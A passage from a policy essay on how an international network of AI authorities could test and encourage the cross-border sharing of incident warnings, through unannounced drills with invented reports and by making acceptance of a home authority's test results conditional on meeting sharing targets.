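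Unannounced drills with invented incidents can also measure how quickly members pass on warnings. A secretariat could place an invented report in a home authority's intake system and tell only one senior official, who would make sure that nobody alerts the public or shuts down a real service. It would then time each step until the warning reached the right official in each partner country. The World Internet Conference points to public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise in April 2026 to test how information and staff moved across borders. A drill shows that an authority can send a warning, but it is weaker evidence that the authority would send one that could damage a national company.

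Publishing the figures may not change behaviour by itself. In a 2016 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the law professor Janet Austin doubted that IOSCO's reviews of securities law would persuade every country to correct the deficiencies they identified. She recommended making access to something useful conditional on reform. An AI network could do this by having host authorities accept a home authority's test results only while it met the targets for passing on incidents. A developer that wanted to avoid repeating its tests in ten countries would then have a reason to press its own government to share.
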